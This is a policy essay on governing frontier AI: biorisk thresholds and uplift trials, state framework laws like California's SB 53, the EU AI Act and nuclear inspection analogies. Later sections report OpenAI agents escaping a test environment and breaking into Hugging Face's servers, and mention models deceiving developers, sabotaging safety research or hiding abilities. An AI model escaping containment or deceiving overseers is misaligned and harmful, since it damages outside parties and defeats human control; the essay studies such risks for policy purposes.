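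Lawmakers can also make the developer account for weak elicitation, since a rule that ignores it gives the developer an incentive to test lazily. If the developer had to assume that its testers might have missed 10 points, the highest passing score would fall from 41 to about 32. The developer could then recover some of the difference by showing that its elicitation was thorough.

Developers' own thresholds tend to favour a finding of "not crossed". *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* explains why this is so for Anthropic's higher biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. To conclude that a model has crossed it, the company needs evidence that the model can help with nearly the whole process of developing a weapon, whereas a single step at which the model seems to fail is enough to conclude that it has not. The essay argues that this bias can arise without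 bad faith, because the company cannot ethically test the whole process.

Anthropic has sometimes applied safeguards before it was sure a model needed them. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). It also treats its current models as past the lower biological threshold as a precaution, while admitting that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether they are. In effect, Anthropic accepts the burden of proving that a model is below the lower threshold, where it already has the safeguards. It has not done so at the higher threshold, though it still restricted some biological uses of Mythos 5 and 5.1 more tightly. A law could take this choice away from the company by stating in advance who bears the burden of proof.

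### Trials with people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a type of virus common in gene therapy.

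The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using models, but no instruction in laboratory techniques. They had to work out the methods themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

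The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the people with models also finished the task about six days sooner. They also generally got further through each procedure.

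Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with either a small reduction in the chance of success or more than a doubling.

Hong and colleagues sized the trial for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished in either group that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants may also have used the models poorly. Of those with access, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although the tasks often required them to judge things by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

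The result also cannot show what a determined group could do. The trial left out some of the hardest parts of the process, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but an attacker might have more skill, more time or better tools than the participants. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models they tested are also now well over a year old.

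If a law had set its threshold at a doubling of success, this trial would not have settled the matter, because the interval includes both no effect and a doubling. Whichever side had the burden of proof would have lost. A larger trial would give a clearer answer, but it would probably come late. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while this trial was still running, and the results came out about six months after it ended. Requiring such a trial before each release would delay models considerably, so a regulator could realistically demand one only occasionally.

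Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with tasks done at a computer. In their study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who worked without models on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The study was smaller than Hong's laboratory trial, and its participants and questions were not fully comparable, but several of the models were the same.

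The most likely explanation for the gap is that models are much better at answering questions about laboratory work than at helping a beginner do it. A threshold that refers to "uplift" without naming the task would therefore let the developer choose which test to run. It could run the laboratory trial and report no significant effect, or run the computer tasks and report a fourfold effect.

### Expert judgment

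Anthropic relies heavily on experts in biology and chemical defence to judge whether a model has crossed its higher biological threshold. They work through a catastrophic scenario with the model, then rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could provide) and rate the feasibility of the resulting plan on a separate scale. These ratings make expert opinions comparable across models, and the experts can also notice faults that a benchmark would not record. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, guesses presented as figures, and overoptimistic plans that the model readily revised when they challenged it.

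Experts' ratings can vary widely. Two of the chemistry experts thought Mythos 5.1 was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. MCNAIR noted that only three experts had rated the model's help with chemical weapons, and that the evaluations as a whole may have involved fewer than ten. With so few experts, replacing one could noticeably change the result. MCNAIR agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold but called for an outside body to check the unpublished evidence.

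Another of Anthropic's exercises tested more directly whether a model could replace scarce specialists, as the higher threshold requires. Five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models, worked on protecting crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise for this task, though specialists still caught technical problems that it missed. A regulator could reasonably read this as a warning sign for the higher threshold. But designing a defence is a different task from developing a weapon, and five teams are too few to establish much.

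In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. It released the model on 9 November along with Fable, a version with stronger safeguards for general use (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Teams had used Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours on scenarios about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still found frequent failures of judgment.

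Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees with the decision, but asks what higher number would have changed it. Anthropic's threshold sets no such number. It also has no rule for weighing the estimate of time saved, which had nearly doubled, against the feasibility scores, which stayed low. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would reveal a step change in advance, because each model looks like a modest improvement on the last until someone finds a way around the weaknesses that made earlier models seem safe.

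His doubt applies to benchmarks and trials too, since they also depend on how people use the model at the time. But Anthropic could add the missing trigger. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* proposes keeping the existing thresholds and adding earlier ones, tied to evidence a company can collect. One might be based on how quickly people complete a task with the model, and another on how much they have to correct its work. The company would commit in advance to which results require stronger protections. An outside auditor could then check whether a result had reached the trigger, even if experts still disagreed about the overall danger.

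### When a proxy drifts from its purpose

A rule can also start well and then fail because what it measures no longer tracks its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* collects examples from the law of new technology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit, so they did not count as being in orbit. In 1992, Congress required royalties on digital recording devices but excluded recordings on computer hard drives from its definition. A court later found that the law did not cover an early MP3 player, and the law became obsolete within six years.

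Other rules cover too much. A 2011 Nevada law defined self-driving cars so broadly that it covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. Technological progress can also make a proxy outdated again and again, as it did with the old export limits on computer speed.

Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the test is saturated and cannot distinguish a model that has just reached the maximum from one that is far more capable. A threshold set on an older test may also stop separating dangerous models from ordinary ones, because most new models score above it. Questions leak too. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found items from two of the benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of them early. A model may score well because it saw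 the answers in training.

Gupta and Reddie propose live benchmarks, which evaluators would continually update and run on new systems. The tests would cover dangerous tasks in weapons development, cyberattacks and military operations, and measure what a system can do with particular data, algorithms and chips. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, would design the tests. Companies' models would run in a secure government computing facility. If the tests showed that someone could carry out a dangerous task with mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its export limits immediately. Officials would still limit compute, but they would base the limits on measured abilities.

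This would help with saturation and leaked questions. It would help less with the difference between answering questions and working in a laboratory, because even an up-to-date test can overstate what a beginner could achieve. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that companies could tune their models to the tests, and that a central evaluator could become a bottleneck that favours whoever has the best access to it. They want the evaluators to be independent of developers and mostly open about how they build the tests.

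Changing a legal limit is also slower than changing a test. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and wait 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. They can skip some of these steps, for example when they have good cause, but doing so makes a legal challenge more likely. Frequent updates would also make planning harder for developers, because the limit could change between the start of a training run and the model's release. Legislators could reduce both problems by putting the purpose and the updating procedure in the law and leaving the test itself to an agency.

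### Law without a single number

Legal duties do not always depend on a measurable parameter. The Sherman Act, the basis of US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and courts decide what that means in each case using economic evidence. Traffic law uses both numbers and judgment, since a driver can break the law by exceeding the speed limit or by driving recklessly below it. Lawmakers could do the same for AI by using a compute threshold to determine which developers must submit evidence and a broader standard to judge that evidence. The FRONTIER Act, a bill to license outside verifiers, includes a cost-benefit standard that would also require judgment.

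Numerical thresholds still have advantages over vague rules. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that "Speed Limit 55" is easier to follow and enforce consistently than "drive safely", even though some driving above 55 is safe. A vague rule can also cover much more than lawmakers intended. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act banned unauthorised access to computers, and prosecutors used it to charge people for breaking a website's terms of service before courts narrowed the law's meaning.

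In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would require companies to evaluate their models for "severe risk". Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint never defines the term, and that there are no agreed methods for evaluating cyber or weapons capabilities. She compares the blueprint with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

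Judgment works in antitrust law because an independent court hears both sides and gives reasons that later courts can use. Even so, it took the Supreme Court until 1911, 21 years after the Sherman Act, to settle that the law banned only unreasonable restraints of trade. Developers' capability thresholds also leave much to judgment, but the developer both supplies the evidence and decides. An antitrust court can usually examine what a company has done, while someone judging whether a model is dangerous has to decide before the harm occurs, often within weeks. A law that relied on judgment would therefore have to specify who decides and whether the developer may release the model while waiting for the decision.

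## Laws that require a developer to follow its own framework

A developer that breaks a voluntary safety promise risks little more than its reputation. Legislators can instead require developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so that breaking the framework also breaks the law. Each developer still chooses its own capability thresholds, tests and safeguards, so the legislature does not have to define a dangerous capability while experts disagree about how to measure one.

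California adopted a law in 2025 that requires developers to follow their own frameworks, and New York and Illinois have since done the same. In the EU, an authority can also decide that a developer's safeguards are too weak, regardless of what the developer promised in its framework. US officials can use consumer protection law too, which long predates AI statutes and treats some broken promises as deception.

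### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for a policy report. Legislators wrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025).

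The law covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later training counts toward that total, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law would therefore cover a company that used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10^25 to refine it, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Only "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must have a framework. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train a very capable model without publishing one, though it would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

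Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether people outside the company can verify that the law covers a model, which they mostly cannot do now.

A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. These include:

- defining and assessing capability thresholds
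- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that evades oversight.

The word "approaches" gives developers a lot of discretion. A company has to explain how it sets thresholds, but the law does not require any particular threshold. A framework stating that the company seldom uses outside assessors might well satisfy the item on third parties.

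The law is more specific about the harm that frameworks must address. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a threshold for severe harm that is many times higher, so a developer that planned only for harm on that scale could miss dangers the law counts as catastrophic.

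The central duty is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. This duty applies to the document a developer publishes to satisfy the law, which may not be its best-known policy. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The duty to comply may therefore not cover a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. A developer could exploit this by making weaker commitments in its legally required framework than in its voluntary policy.

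The ban on misleading statements partly closes this gap. Developers covered by the law may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

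A developer can change its framework without the state's approval. It must review the text at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so a new version could be in use for weeks before the public sees it. The state does not assess the justification. A rewrite as large as the one Anthropic made to its voluntary policy in February 2026 would be lawful if the company published its reasons on time.

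When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

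Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is hurt. An unauthorised cyberattack that injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage would count only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it would not count. The state might therefore never learn of many of the near misses that would be most useful for judging whether a framework works.

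Employees are the state's other main source of information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. A breach of the developer's own framework now counts as a breach of the law. Staff in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If an employee shows that a report protected by SB 53 contributed to retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee every month on the investigation.

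Only the attorney general can sue for a breach of SB 53, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The law does not create inspectors or require an outside audit.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments, and signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text replaced the original provisions with a close copy of SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

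The main difference is that New York has a regulator with power to make rules. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office, paid for by the large developers, within the Department of Financial Services. The office may add reporting and publication requirements, and must agree to any alternative schedule for reports on internal use. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects, and must report incidents within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. A large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which covers only the developer's identity, offices, owners and contacts. New York did not copy California's whistleblower protections and does not require an outside audit.

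Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires AI developers to follow their own frameworks. It is the first state AI law to require an independent audit, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer, from 2028, to hire a third party every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the act's framework section, including the duty to follow its own framework. The act gives the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must describe material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and recommend improvements.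 It may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment cannot depend on the result.

Because this is a compliance audit, the auditor could report that a company had skipped a promised test, but has no duty to judge whether the test was any good. The state sees less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Even if those offices request the report, the law lets the developer redact it.

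### A dispute over one phrase

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having reached the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, at that level, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misconduct by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them (Fortune, 2026).

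OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to a clarification in the safety report released with the model. Fortune explained that, according to the report, the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

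The case could depend on which reading is adopted. On the Midas Project's reading, the attorney general would have to show only that the model had reached the High level and that the safeguards were missing. On OpenAI's reading, the attorney general would also have to show that the model had long-range autonomy, which has no standard test and which OpenAI itself judges under the framework. A vague condition can therefore make a case depend on what a model can do, which is much harder for outsiders to establish than what the company did.

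If the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI may have complied throughout. If it changed the meaning, OpenAI had to publish the change with a justification within 30 days, and a court would have to decide which version applied on the day of release. Acting in good faith might not protect OpenAI, because SB 53 makes an exception for misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not for failing to comply with a framework.

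The Midas Project could publicise its interpretation but could not sue to enforce SB 53, because only the attorney general can. Legislators could make similar cases easier by requiring courts to interpret ambiguous wording against the developer that wrote it, as they often do with contracts drafted by one side. New York's office might use its rulemaking power to require developers to publish how they interpret a threshold before a model reaches it.

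Precise promises need less interpretation. If a developer promises a report within 30 days, an official can check the date. Google DeepMind's promise to reduce the remaining risk to "an acceptable level" before external release is much harder to enforce, because the official would first have to establish what level is acceptable. The most important promises in developers' frameworks tend to be similarly imprecise.

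### Broken promises as deception

Officials can act against a false safety promise without an AI law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

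The FTC has for decades used its power to police deceptive practices against companies that broke their own privacy policies. When Facebook settled such a case in 2011, it agreed to outside assessments of its privacy practices every two years for 20 years. A deception case can therefore lead a company to accept outside checks that no statute required.

Deception law fits safety frameworks less naturally than privacy policies. Investigators can check a factual claim, such as that a company tests its models in a sealed environment, against the company's records. A promise about a future model is harder to call deceptive, especially if the company reserved the right to change its policy. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, few of whom read a safety framework before subscribing to a chatbot. Many of the people at risk from a cyberattack or an engineered disease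 would not be customers.

The FTC can challenge a practice as unfair even if the developer made no promise about it. The agency must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, who cannot reasonably avoid it, and that the benefits do not outweigh the injury. Applying this test comes closer to judging whether safeguards are adequate, but it would be difficult to prove likely injury from a catastrophe that has not happened.

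In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. The demands show that the agency considers safety practices within its authority, but they are not findings that either company broke the law.

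States have similar powers and have gone further. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, alleging that the company had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe (Fortune, 2026). That case concerns harms such as self-harm and violence, not capability thresholds. A more relevant dispute followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that its actions may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

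California opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The Attorney General's office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

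On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It describes a roughly two-and-a-half-day attack involving hundreds of agents, which OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face told the company. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

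OpenAI responded that California's suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The unfair competition law bans "unlawful" practices, however, and can cover breaches of other statutes. The choice may reflect the remedies Bonta wants. He has asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, whereas SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. The nuisance claim also does not depend on what OpenAI promised, so if it succeeds, the court could order better safeguards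 even where the company's policies did not require them.

### Adequacy under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents, whatever the company itself has promised. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

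The Act's Code of Practice explains how a company can meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show the European Commission's AI Office that it complies in another adequate way.

Under the safety chapter, each company writes a framework and gives the AI Office a largely unredacted copy. The framework must define measurable tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the company's model has reached, so that the framework covers more than the dangers the company has already dealt with. The company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report containing its risk assessment and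 its reasons for release. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or that it could not find qualified evaluators.

The developer must regularly assess whether it has followed its framework and whether the framework is adequate for the risks. The developer makes these assessments first, as it does under American law, but a European authority, unlike an American one, can disagree about whether the framework is adequate.

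The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, order it withdrawn from the market, and fine companies that do not comply.

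Before ordering measures, the EU's AI Office can open a formal dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. Officials could use this less-noticed power to replace a vague promise about self-set thresholds with a specific one, negotiated with full knowledge of the model. In California, by contrast, a company can revise its own promise at any time.

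| Jurisdiction | When the main duties apply | Outside check | Deadline for reporting incidents | Can an authority reject weak safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Since January 2026 | None required | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Not under SB 53 |
| New York | January 2027 | None required | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No, but it can require more disclosure |
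| Illinois | Mostly January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Yearly compliance audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No |
| EU | Since August 2025 for new models; enforcement since August 2026 | Outside model evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Yes |

The European rules also have gaps. They apply to models that companies place on the EU market, so they may not cover a model used only inside an American company, while California requires summaries of risk from internal use. The AI Office, which has had its enforcement powers for only four months, must also show that a risk is serious before it can order a withdrawal. Like everyone else, it has to rely on uncertain tests and scarce experts.

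### Flexibility and its price

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case for California's approach. It argues that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices, and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. Several of the report's contributors and advisers have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports, which gives them relevant experience but also an interest in the approach.

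The argument is strongest for tests and thresholds. A law written in 2023 around the best evaluations then available would now require companies to run tests that nearly every leading model passes. Under SB 53, a company can adopt a better test immediately, and anyone can compare the published frameworks and ask why one developer's is less demanding than another's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

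The main objection is that these laws enforce consistency with a developer's own framework rather than safety. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. One promised to test its model every three months and tests three days late. The other promised to test only "as appropriate" and decides that no test is necessary. The first company has broken its framework, while the second probably has not, even though it did less to protect the public. The more careful company faces the greater legal risk because it made a promise that an official can check.

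The duty still protects against hasty or hidden departures from a reasonable framework. Before SB 53, a developer under pressure to release a model could ignore its own published policy without breaking any AI safety law. Now it must at least change the framework openly and give a reason, or risk a lawsuit. The duty offers little protection against a framework that was weak from the start, or one that a company weakens in public.

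Ziosi and colleagues write that, even with SB 53, California must strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They also say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 itself provides few means of doing so. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries that developers write about themselves. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports on a proposal to go further by stationing independent safety auditors inside the companies building the most advanced models.

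For now, the attorney general mostly has to ask for evidence after something has gone wrong. In the Hugging Face case, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

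## Declarations and inspections in nuclear and chemical control

California's attorney general began demanding records from OpenAI only after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nuclear and chemical inspectors work from declarations that governments send them regularly, instead of waiting for an incident. A declaration is a formal statement of what the country holds, makes or plans. The inspectors check, on site or in the records, whether it is correct, meaning that what it states is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no inspectors, so its members have to trust each other's statements to be correct and complete.

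### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear material to checks, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which staff gather information about a country, decide what to check, carry out the checks and draw a conclusion. The IAEA reports that in 2024 its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The average was a little over two per location, so the method has to work with very few visits.

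The country first declares the design of each facility and the amount, form and location of the nuclear material in it. It should report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors then check the material much as auditors check a bank, a comparison the IAEA itself makes. They compare the facility's books with the government's reports and confirm that the material is really there by counting, weighing and measuring it, or by sending small samples to a laboratory. The books should balance:

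material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500, ships 480 and measures 314 at the end. On paper, 300 + 500 − 480 − 314 = 6 kilograms are missing. Small gaps are normal, because every measurement has some error and material gets stuck in pipes. But the error grows with the amount a plant handles. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures them to within 1%, the books could be wrong by 80 kilograms even if no one has stolen anything.

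To decide which gaps matter, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% of that isotope. The inspectors' goal is to notice if one significant quantity goes missing, and this determines how much they have to check. Imagine a store with 100 containers, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium. A thief would need to empty four of them. If inspectors open 44 at random, the probability that they miss all four is

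56/100 × 55/99 × 54/98 × 53/97 ≈ 0.09

so they have about a 91% chance of finding at least one empty container. Opening only 16 would still give them an even chance.

The time it takes to turn material into bomb parts determines how often inspectors need to check. The IAEA estimates that this takes seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium, one to three months for plutonium in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter (IAEA, 2025).

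Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors can be reasonably confident that the last measurement still holds. The agency also has almost 300 unattended monitoring systems, some of which send data to Vienna. These measures help catch tricks that accounting alone might miss, such as borrowing material from another plant for an inspection, replacing fuel with dummies, or hiding a theft within normal measurement error.

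### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could establish that a country's declaration was correct but not that it was complete, as the Carnegie Endowment (2012) explains. The system was based on the assumption that a country wanting a bomb would divert material from a declared plant, because building a separate secret industry would be too expensive and too easy to notice. After the Gulf War, the IAEA found nuclear activities at thirty sites in Iraq. Iraq had declared only one of them as containing nuclear material, according to the Washington Institute.

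Most of Iraq's secret nuclear programme was far from anything the inspectors visited, but some of it was at declared sites, in buildings they were not allowed to enter. The Australian foreign ministry's paper *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol* traces this restriction to negotiations between 1969 and 1971. Some governments feared that inspections would become a cover for industrial espionage, so negotiators limited routine access to agreed "strategic points". The first evidence of Iraq's enrichment work came from microscopic uranium particles on the clothes of hostages Iraq had held.

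The IAEA already had the formal power to demand a special inspection anywhere in a country. By about 2008, when the Australian paper appeared, it had used this power against a suspected secret activity only once, in North Korea in 1993. DFAT suggests that disuse led to further disuse, because the longer the power went unused, the more extreme using it seemed.

The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each country can sign. Signatories also declare their manufacture of parts for enrichment machines, their nuclear fuel research that involves no nuclear material, and their ten-year plans for nuclear fuel. Inspectors can go anywhere on a declared nuclear site, with two hours' notice or less if they are already there for an inspection. They can also visit places outside these sites on 24 hours' notice to resolve a question or inconsistency,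 and take environmental samples. The IAEA can reach its "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the protocol is in force there. By June 2026, it had reached that conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS.

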